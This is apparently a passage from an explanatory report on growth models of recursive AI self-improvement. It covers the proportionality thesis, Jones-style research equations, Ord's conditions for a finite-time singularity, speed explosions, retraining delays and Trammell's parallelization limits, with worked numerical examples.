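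If p is below 1, the thesis is false, but the consequences are much milder than in the formula G′ = cG^e. With a design elasticity (e) of 0.5, humans at 100 built a machine at 110, and the series never passed 121. If p is 0.5 in the growth equation and progress starts at 10 points a year, then A = (10 + t/2)², with t in years. A passes 121 after two years, 400 after twenty and 10,000 after 180.

The generation formula and the growth equation differ in what a system can achieve with more time. In the generation formula, c and e limit the best machine a designer can ever build, so another century of work won't help a machine at 121. In the growth equation, a system at 121 could keep adding 11 points a year indefinitely, even if no successor were better at research. Ord's table of growth rates shows that A has no ceiling even if progress slows exponentially as A rises (dA/dt = exp(−A)), though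 it then grows extremely slowly, roughly as the logarithm of time.

Neither assumption is obviously right. The growth equation leaves out the possibility that some designs are beyond a given mind, however long it works, and the generation formula leaves out the knowledge and tools that researchers accumulate without becoming more intelligent. The history of computing so far fits the growth equation better, since the machines people can build have improved enormously since Turing's day while human intelligence has hardly changed. But we would see the same thing if there were a limit to what humans can design and we were still well below it.

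### Putting the ceiling back

To get a ceiling, we can subtract a term that starts small and grows faster than the rest of the equation. The standard example is logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

The ceiling is K. If A starts at 100 and K is 10,000, the extra term slows growth by only 1% at first, by 10% when A reaches 1,000, and by half when A reaches 5,000. Growth follows an S-curve that looks exponential early on.

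Ord applies the same idea to faster growth by subtracting a damping function from f(A), the speed of progress without damping. The damping function is close to zero at first but eventually catches up with f(A), and A levels off where the two are equal. The damping could come from a system having little left to improve, or from the strain of its growing size and complexity. In the second case, progress could stop well short of the best possible system. Burtsev's model of a research paradigm includes a limit of the first kind, and its measure of difficulty doubles each time the remaining distance to the limit halves.

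Damping can be very hard to notice in advance. If we add the logistic factor to an equation with p = 1.2, the percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches a sixth of the ceiling. With a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level, the growth rate would rise for the first seven doublings, and fewer than three more would remain. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats all acceleration as part of an S-curve, because returns must eventually fall near some physical limit.

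### The equation for AI research

So far p has been an arbitrary number. Most recent models derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two parameters describe obstacles.

λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate.

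β (beta) is positive and measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the percentage growth rate of A falls. To keep that rate steady, the number of researchers has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. Jones attributed past steady growth to a growing population.

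AI changes the equation because better technology can supply the researchers. If A is the efficiency of AI software, C is a fixed amount of computing power and AI does all the research, then L = CA. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Since C is fixed, this is the original growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is greater than β. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999) had already used the same step in models where AI researchers speed up progress in computer hardware.

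We can express the same condition with the returns to research, r = λ/β. If r is 0.5, each doubling of A quadruples the number of researchers needed to double it again at the same pace, but AI supplies only twice as many, so growth slows. If r is 2, the number needed rises only 1.4 times, so growth accelerates. If r is 1, the number needed doubles along with the supply, so growth stays steady.

r is also the number of times that software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort, provided that effort grows at a steady rate. Forethought explains the idea with a simple system that reinvests a tenth of its output. At first, 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, of which 2 go back in, so input grows by 1%. Suppose that each doubling of input doubles output twice, so that r is 2. Then 400 units produce 80, and input grows by 2%. At 800 units, output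 is 320 and input grows by 4%. If output had doubled only once each time, growth would have stayed at 1%.

Ord writes r for the exponent that this report calls p, which can be confused with the r used here for λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 but p is 1.1. The two always pass 1 together, so confusing them doesn't change whether growth explodes, but it does change how fast. Because p = 1 + β(r − 1), the same r can give different values of p depending on β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2 but p is only 1.05. If the first doubling takes a year, the singularity comes after about 15 years when p is 1.1 and about 29 years when p is 1.05.

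*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the exponent into two feedback loops. The first is the direct effect of existing technology on further progress, 1 − β in Jones's equation. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this second loop is the product of the elasticities of its two steps. If λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research labour, the exponent is 0.5 + (0.8 × 1) = 1.3. If the same gain adds only 0.5% to research labour, the exponent is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9, and the growth rate falls over time.

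It's also uncertain whether values of β from human research apply to AI. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might become harder to find. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, and an AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this problem. The other is that the easy discoveries have already been made. They observe that AI may improve the search for new ideas but would not change what there is to find.

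### When does growth reach infinity?

In the power-law equation, any growth that eventually outpaces every exponential also has a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. He replaces kA^p with a general function f(A) and asks how long A takes to climb from its starting level to infinity. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

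If f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity if this integral is finite, and none if it is infinite.

The equation dA/dt = A log A gives growth between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A never becomes infinite at a finite time. With natural logarithms and a starting level of 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, and it has 22,027 digits after ten. If the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite after about 0.43 units.

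Aghion and colleagues call growth like A log A a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every moment. A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity. They remark that writers who predict a date for the singularity don't always mean the same type.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise in practice if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological singularity, thought this form more plausible than a power above 1. But duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push growth out of such a narrow range. A better reason to expect explosive growth without a singularity, also from Ord, is that generation times probably can't shrink to zero.

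### What can finite data tell us?

No finite stretch of data can confirm or exclude a singularity without an assumption about the form of f, because whether the whole integral is finite depends on levels of A that nobody has observed yet. The integral over the observed range is always finite if progress never stops there. The growth exponent could drop from 1.2 to 0.8 immediately after the last measurement, or rise from 0.8 to 1.2.

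Smooth curves can mislead us in the same way. Progress at a speed of A^1.05 leads to a singularity, while progress at a speed of A log A doesn't. Yet at A = 1,000, a 1% rise in A raises the speed by 1.05% in the first case and by about 1.14% in the second. This percentage, the elasticity, stays higher for A log A until A reaches about 485 million. Ord gives another example, in which monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If growth keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every time t, though people might take the first few months for the start of a singularity.

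Thorstad's example of a trend that later broke down is world population, whose growth accelerated for many centuries before it slowed. By Forethought's rough figures, successive doublings from 200 million people took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, the last ending at 6.4 billion in about 2000.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI progress may also come in temporary "growth spurts", because AI will help more with some parts of research than with others. In one of their examples, training a model requires two processes. Suppose each uses 50 units of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to nothing, the total falls only from 100 units to 50, so efficiency doubles, perhaps very quickly, and then stops improving. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at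 most double its efficiency.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They propose that developers estimate p from logged data by checking how quickly the rate of improvement rises with capability. The estimate can describe recent growth but can't rule out an explosion at higher levels of capability. It also depends on the scale used for capability, although they say that it is unaffected by any order-preserving rescaling of the losses from which they calculate capability. Suppose that p is 0.5 and capability, A, is 1. If we add 9 to every capability score, A becomes 10, and a 1% rise on the new scale is a 10% rise on the old one. The estimate of p then rises from 0.5 to 5, although the system hasn't changed.

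Their other proposal is stronger because it bases its assumption about f on physics and engineering. If limits on electricity or memory bandwidth keep the speed of progress below some fixed maximum at every level of A, the integral must be infinite, so there can be no singularity. Developers can conclude this without extrapolating a trend. But the argument depends on the limit being real, and progress below the maximum speed could still be dangerously fast.

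### Several technologies at once

The equation for AI software holds computing power fixed and treats research as a single activity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops both simplifications. It models an "innovation network" in which several sectors do research, and progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive.

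A network can explode even if none of its parts would explode alone. Suppose the rate of progress in software is proportional to software^0.7 × chips^0.4, and the rate of progress in chips is proportional to chips^0.7 × software^0.4. If chips stay fixed, software's percentage growth rate falls over time because its exponent is below 1. The same is true of chips if software stays fixed. But if the two rise together, the exponents add up to 1.1, and growth explodes.

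To find the general condition, we list how strongly each technology affects progress in every other, and arrange these elasticities in a matrix. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the result, growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This number measures how strongly the network as a whole feeds back on itself. For a single technology it is just p, and in the example of software and chips it is 1.1. (Forethought uses a simpler rule of thumb, which is to add up the values of r for the separate loops and ask whether the total is above 1.)

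Davidson and colleagues identify two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up research in others. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

The economic loop had already appeared in an earlier model by Aghion and colleagues. There, machines do all the research, and the economy buys more machines as technology improves. With a fixed stock of machines, growth could fade. But the stock grows along with technology, and the result is a singularity as long as β is below 1. They also found that full automation isn't always necessary. A singularity can occur when machines do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, if technology raises output strongly enough and plenty of one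 input can make up for a shortage of another. (Phil Trammell later found a mistake in the last step of their proof and supplied a correct one.)

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years, assuming that AI fully automates software research and automates 5% of tasks in other sectors. The 5% is a modest assumption, but the full automation of software research is not, and the simulation doesn't predict when that will happen. The six years are best read as Ord recommends reading all such dates, as a time before which something outside the model must take over.

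One candidate is a bottleneck, meaning a necessary task that fails to keep up. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues worry more about tasks that machines can perform but can't greatly improve. They estimate that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. If an essential step in making better AI is as hard to improve as a power station, progress will eventually depend on that step, however large p is for the rest.

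## Would ever-faster AI researchers be enough, without smarter ones?

Ever-faster AI researchers could speed up technology enormously, but they would lead to intelligence far above ours only if more thinking can substitute for better thinking. They also may or may not be able to keep getting faster at an accelerating rate. For that to happen, the work needed for each gain in speed must not grow too quickly, and every delay in the process must keep shrinking.

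### More researchers, or faster ones?

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the pace of this decline depends on the number of computer scientists. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost should therefore halve every two years. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial scientists for the same money, and they bring the cost down faster still. In symbols,

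dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where c is the size of the scientific community (1 at the start), x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending and A is a constant. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time. If a year's budget initially buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, this takes about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes a little over 21.

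Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but he thought the community could well grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to people receiving all of the previous century's advances in a single year, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers.

Yudkowsky's 1996 article *Staring into the Singularity* considers researchers who become faster, whereas Solomonoff's become more numerous. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Once AI researchers match human ones, their first doubling takes two years. They run on the computers they improve, so they then think twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, by which time speed has passed every finite level.

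The difference between the two versions matters because extra researchers get in one another's way. In Jones's equation for research, the parameter λ measures this loss, but a fixed team that thinks twice as fast simply does two years' work in one. If λ is 0.5 and β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 0.8, then multiplying the researchers leads to slowing growth, while speeding them up leads to a singularity. (Solomonoff assumed that progress was proportional to numbers. In an afterthought he suggested that one large machine could do even better than that, because its parts would share information far more fully than separate people can.)

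Computers have already become much faster without setting off this process, but the engineers who design them still think at the same speed. Better tools help them less than one might expect. *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues that if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, their progress would stay well above its 1998 level.

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as logically independent, so either could explode without the other. He also considers a combined case, in which AI researchers produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent every two subjective years. Both quantities then pass every finite level within four years. A hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations, as before, but the last 39 of them fit into the final day and a half. In this case intelligence keeps rising because of the proportionality thesis, while the doubling of speed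 shortens the time each generation takes.

### How much work does each doubling take?

Yudkowsky's series depends on every doubling taking the same amount of subjective work. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this almost at once in a mailing-list post, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). He said that computer power was not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

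Hanson (1998) observed in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that over the previous half century, doubling times in computer hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would double the pace of progress, or that a crowd of computer researchers could have achieved much in 1700. These examples are about adding researchers rather than speeding them up, so they count more directly against Solomonoff's version. But the 1700 example is awkward for both versions, because it suggests that some progress has to wait for advances elsewhere.

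In a reply the same day, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified assuming that doubling times would stay constant forever, and said the scenario was not a plausible forecast. He still expected very fast progress, partly because the series left out any increase in intelligence.

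To see how much depends on the premise, suppose each doubling needs m times as much subjective work as the one before. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes two years and m is below 2, the infinite series of doublings takes 4/(2 − m) years.

| Work per doubling, compared with the last (m) | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
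|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half as long | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 25% less time | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 5% less time | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | the same time | 20 years | never ends |
| 2.5 | 25% more time | 67 years | never ends |

So the argument still holds if each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, which only moves the limit from four years to eight. At m = 2, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed is just enough to keep up with the extra work, and growth is an ordinary exponential. Ord points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per chip or per dollar, has needed ever more labour to keep it going, which suggests that m is above 1 for hardware. Whether it is above 2 depends on the measured returns to research.

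### Delays that faster thinking cannot shorten

A faster researcher still has to wait for a furnace to heat up. Suppose m is 1, as in Yudkowsky's series, but each doubling also needs three months of manufacturing. The doublings now take 27 months, then 15, 9, 6 and 4.5, approaching three months but never going below it. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are only four times as fast as at the start.

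Growth settles into an exponential, with speed doubling every three months, or rising sixteenfold each year. That is still fast enough for speed to have risen a millionfold after nine years. But once growth is exponential, the researchers' extra speed hardly helps, because they spend almost all their time waiting. At 1,000 times human speed, three months of manufacturing would feel like 250 years.

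Faster AI researchers might use the wait to plan a larger improvement. If each three-month round multiplies capability by more than the last, growth can be much faster than exponential even though the delay never shrinks. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million within 15 months. Capability is still finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then.

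Ord turns this into a general theorem about growth in discrete steps. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop from one system to its improved successor. Capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if

1. the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
2. capability rises without bound as the number of generations grows.

Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. Without the first, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. Without the second, capability is bounded, so it stays finite even after infinitely many generations. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level within a finite time.

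Meeting one condition, however easily, cannot make up for failing the other. Ord compares two processes. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. This process has no singularity, because the sum of 1/n grows without limit and so the generations take infinite time. In the second, generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and generation n adds only 1/n to capability. This process does have a singularity, because its generation times sum to about 100.6 while its capability grows without limit.

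A process without a singularity can be far faster than one with a singularity over any range that matters. Starting from 1, the process without a singularity passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after about two units of time, while the other takes about 64 units to gain 100 points. Ord's theorem determines only which processes reach infinity, so it doesn't show that the process with a singularity is more dangerous.

Applying the theorem also requires distinguishing doubling time from generation time, the length of each round of improvement. Ord shows that a shrinking doubling time indicates growth faster than exponential, but only a shrinking generation time can produce a singularity. If capability doubles in one three-month round, quadruples in the next, rises sixteenfold in the third, and continues in this pattern, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. In Yudkowsky's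 series the two times are the same, because each generation is one doubling.

### Moravec's threshold

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already looked for the exact point at which faster computers lead to a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) derives a singularity by assuming that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed.

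He then doubted the second assumption. A new circuit design and a new algorithm may multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing body of knowledge takes computing power too. So he weakened the link between knowledge and computing speed. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, the singularity returns, which surprised him because he had expected it to require a much stronger link.

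Suppose each generation takes the same subjective work and the first takes two years. If the machines of successive generations run at 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times the original speed, the first four generations take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If they run at 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on times the original speed, the total time grows without limit, though speed still rises a thousandfold in 15 years.

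Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the gap between these cases. The threshold for a singularity lies just above the product n × log n × log(log n) and so on. Speeds that grow as n log n are slightly too slow, but speeds that grow as n(log n)² are fast enough. Ord found that the Zeno condition has the same threshold, because the time for each generation is the fixed amount of work divided by the speed.

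The problem with this argument is its assumption that Moravec's researchers never have to wait for anything except their own thinking. Under that assumption, a singularity looks easy, because it requires far less than doubling every generation.

### How short can a generation become?

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops that could improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips. Finding a better way to train models takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

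He therefore predicts several phases. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, generations shorten and the growth rate climbs. When generation times reach their floor, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. The example with three months of manufacturing goes through the first three phases, with doublings that take 27 months before AI takes over, then less and less time, then barely more than three months. (These phases assume that each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage. Other patterns are possible.)

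The most obvious limit on how fast AI software can improve is the time it takes to train a new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this at about three months for leading models. It concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it, because developers can use better algorithms to shorten training. If software becomes twice as efficient, they can train either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time, as long as enough chips can share the work.

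Forethought's central, very uncertain estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, developers need a sixth doubling to halve the training time as well, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. But if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, which greatly slows the most extreme scenarios.

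Simple simulations in the same research note give larger delays, because they start with long training runs at the moment AI takes over all the research. The table shows how many months each simulation takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run lasts 30 days | Retraining, first run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
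| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining doubles or triples the time in most of these cases, but every simulation still reaches infinity. This is partly due to two lenient assumptions. Developers can keep adding to an existing training run with better algorithms instead of starting from scratch, and training time has no minimum.

A minimum training time could matter well before runs take only minutes. In Forethought's central case, one in every six doublings of software efficiency goes towards faster training. Cutting a three-month run to less than a day takes seven halvings, which would require 42 doublings, or a more than four-trillion-fold gain. If software efficiency could improve only a thousandfold, the run would still last about four weeks. Developers could put more of the gains into speed, but then their models would improve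 less.

Faster AI researchers could also avoid some retraining by improving existing models with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that such workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop despite long training runs and expensive experiments. Ord's reservation about short loops applies here, since they may stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. Collecting training data could cause further delays, though Forethought doubts that this would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

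The evidence on retraining therefore makes an explosion within weeks look unlikely, unless training runs are already much shorter when AI takes over the research. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion that takes a year or two.

### What could speed achieve if the thesis were false?

Suppose the proportionality thesis fails as in Chalmers's example, where each gain in intelligence is half the one before, while speed doubles every two subjective years. Within four objective years, speed would pass every finite level, but intelligence would level off at about 121, on a scale where humans are at 100.

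McDermott argued that AI could not rise far above the human level. Chalmers replied that even if that were true, more and faster minds might take us most of the way to superintelligence. He guesses that a being that could do the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second would be at least as far ahead of us as we are ahead of dogs.

Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being is equivalent to all the project's scientists thinking 158 million times as fast as people do. Speed would have to double just over 27 times. If each doubling required three months of manufacturing and the work required did not increase, the doublings would take about 11 years.

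The comparison is fair for the project's calculations and designs, but not for everything it achieved. The project also built huge plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, which faster thinking alone could not have done in a second. Simulation could replace some of the slow work. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge points out that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and he expects much faster simulation to bring a similar leap. But a simulation is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and researchers often need experiments to find the theory's errors.

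Much smaller speed-ups would be disruptive enough. Ord notes that if AI made AI research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year. For work that needs nothing but thought, the possible gains are much larger. *What about the Singularity?* calculates that a human-level AI running a million times faster than a person would live through more than 8,200 years over a long weekend. (It adds that the AI would more than likely go mad from boredom.)

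### Designs beyond a fixed mind

If a mind could never produce a design, however long it worked, running it faster won't help. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. That seems very unlikely. He allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but the rewiring would improve the mind's quality rather than its speed.

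Humans may differ from dogs in this respect because we write down what we learn, build tools and correct our mistakes. Perhaps a mind that can do these things can eventually understand any design. If so, AI researchers of human quality could reach superintelligence given enough time, and working faster would make that time short. If not, there is a limit to what they can design, and working faster would only get them to it sooner.

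Even if researchers could eventually find any design, some designs may take too long to find in practice. Suppose researchers can recognise a good program when they test it. They could then find the best program of any given length by trying every possibility. But each extra binary digit doubles the number of programs to try, so doubling their speed lets them search programs only one digit longer in the same time. The 27 doublings behind the instant Manhattan Project would let a blind search cover programs 27 digits longer, which is between three and four characters of text.

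Researchers use judgement to discard most options without trying them, and better judgement could give a smarter researcher an advantage that speed can't easily match. Suppose a design involves ten successive choices, and a smarter researcher can narrow each one to a thousandth of the options that a less able colleague would have to consider. If the choices can be tested only in combination, the colleague has 10³⁰ times as many designs to try and would need about 100 doublings of speed to keep up.

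## Do the returns to more researchers tell us the returns to smarter ones?

We can infer little about the returns to smarter researchers from the returns to more researchers. Fields such as chip design have grown by adding people, and today's engineers are about as intelligent as those of fifty years ago. The proportionality thesis is about what would happen if researchers became much more intelligent.

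An illustrative equation keeps the two apart:

research output = N^λ × q^μ

N is the number of researchers, and q is their quality, or how good each one is at research. λ is Jones's allowance for duplicated effort, and μ (mu) is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in quality. If μ is 2, researchers who are twice as good produce four times as much.

Past data give us some evidence about λ, because N has risen enormously, but almost none about μ, because q has hardly changed. Even estimates of λ may be too low if a growing field has to hire weaker people. Suppose λ is 0.7 and μ is 2, but average quality falls by 0.1% for each 1% rise in the number of researchers. Output then rises by only 0.5%, and an economist who looked only at the number of researchers would put λ at 0.5.

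### The same λ with different outcomes

Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 0.5, and β, which measures the growing difficulty of finding ideas, is 0.8. If better software only supplies more copies of the same AI researcher, the growth exponent p is 0.7, so growth slows, as before.

Now suppose that the number of AI researchers stays fixed, but each 1% improvement in software makes them s% better at research. The exponent becomes 1 + μs − β, so growth accelerates if μs is greater than β.

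| What better software brings | μ | s | Growth exponent (p) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies, same quality | any value | 0 | 0.7 | falls |
| Same number, better quality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | falls |
| Same number, better quality | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | falls |
| Same number, better quality | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | steady |
| Same number, better quality | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | rises |

λ is 0.5 in every row, yet the outcome ranges from a slowdown to an explosion. If every generation takes the same short time, the proportionality thesis is true of q in the last two rows and false in the two above them.

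μ has no definite value until we choose a scale for quality. If we squared every quality score, μ would halve and s would double. Their product would stay the same, so researchers need to estimate the product.

### Counting better software as more researchers

Most models sidestep this problem by counting more efficient software as more AI researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues state the assumption openly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity of research effort, and use data on past research to predict what AI effort will achieve.

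Ord sees such a labour explosion as something of a lower bound because an extra option, here raising AI's intelligence, can't make the best available path worse. That is correct, but the model gives a lower bound only if it correctly describes what extra labour can do.

The assumption that only the total amount of labour matters could be wrong if, for example, the extra workers can't do the work. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption held, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

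In his own model, AI must also become able to do a growing share of research tasks. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. In only 7% of them, efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion but the range of tasks didn't grow fast enough, so a model based on efficiency alone would have predicted an explosion that didn't happen. The objection also doesn't apply to Ord's lower bound if AI can already do every part of the research as well as people can, as the models he was discussing assume.

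Tadepalli's model also errs in the other direction, because it counts an AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task. He notes that this leaves out the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

Another difficulty is that many estimates of software progress measure the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running one. If training became ten times cheaper and running a model cost the same, the company would not have more AI researchers. It might use the savings to train a better model, but that would raise q, which the shortcut leaves out.

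### When do extra researchers stop helping?

The labour model also assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. A year's progress would then take just over two hours, even if it required a series of week-long experiments.

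Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption is implausible. The argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. Twice as many workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because the added ones can do the same things as the originals. But two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved little more than one team would have. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

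Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. He includes Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

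He identifies two obstacles to working in parallel in AI research. The first is that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technological advance, such as faster chips. Researchers also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible setting at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings even if each parameter were a single binary digit.

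The second obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising directions. They have some advantages over people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the number that can work together usefully. But he still expects a limit on that number at any given time, and raising the limit is a research problem too.

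In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but that this could change once AI makes them abundant.

This weakens the usual way of predicting an explosion from past growth rates. People usually infer that if the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than research effort, so that r is above 1, growth will accelerate once better algorithms supply the effort themselves. In Trammell's model, there will also be no explosion with fixed computing power if quality has grown more slowly than effort. But if quality has grown faster, whether there will be an explosion also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

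He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with the supply of researchers, the conventional result holds. If it lags behind that supply but still outpaces the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

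A simple extension of Jones's equation illustrates the differences. In this example, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to the supply of AI researchers but a smaller percentage to the number that can work usefully at once. In the table, this limit already applies and the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

| Rise in usable researchers from 1% better software | Growth exponent (p) | Time to reach infinity |
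|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 15 years |
| 0.9% | 1.04 | 37 years |
| 0.83% | 1.00 | never |
| 0.5% | 0.80 | never |

So a limit that rises only slightly more slowly than the supply of researchers can more than double the time to a singularity, and a somewhat tighter limit prevents the singularity. These results depend on λ and β being close together. If β were 0.2, even the case in the last row would lead to a singularity.

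Trammell concludes that automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for one is incomplete. Researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, without confusing that effect with ideas becoming harder to find. Repeating the experiment with more and less capable models would also let researchers estimate μ.

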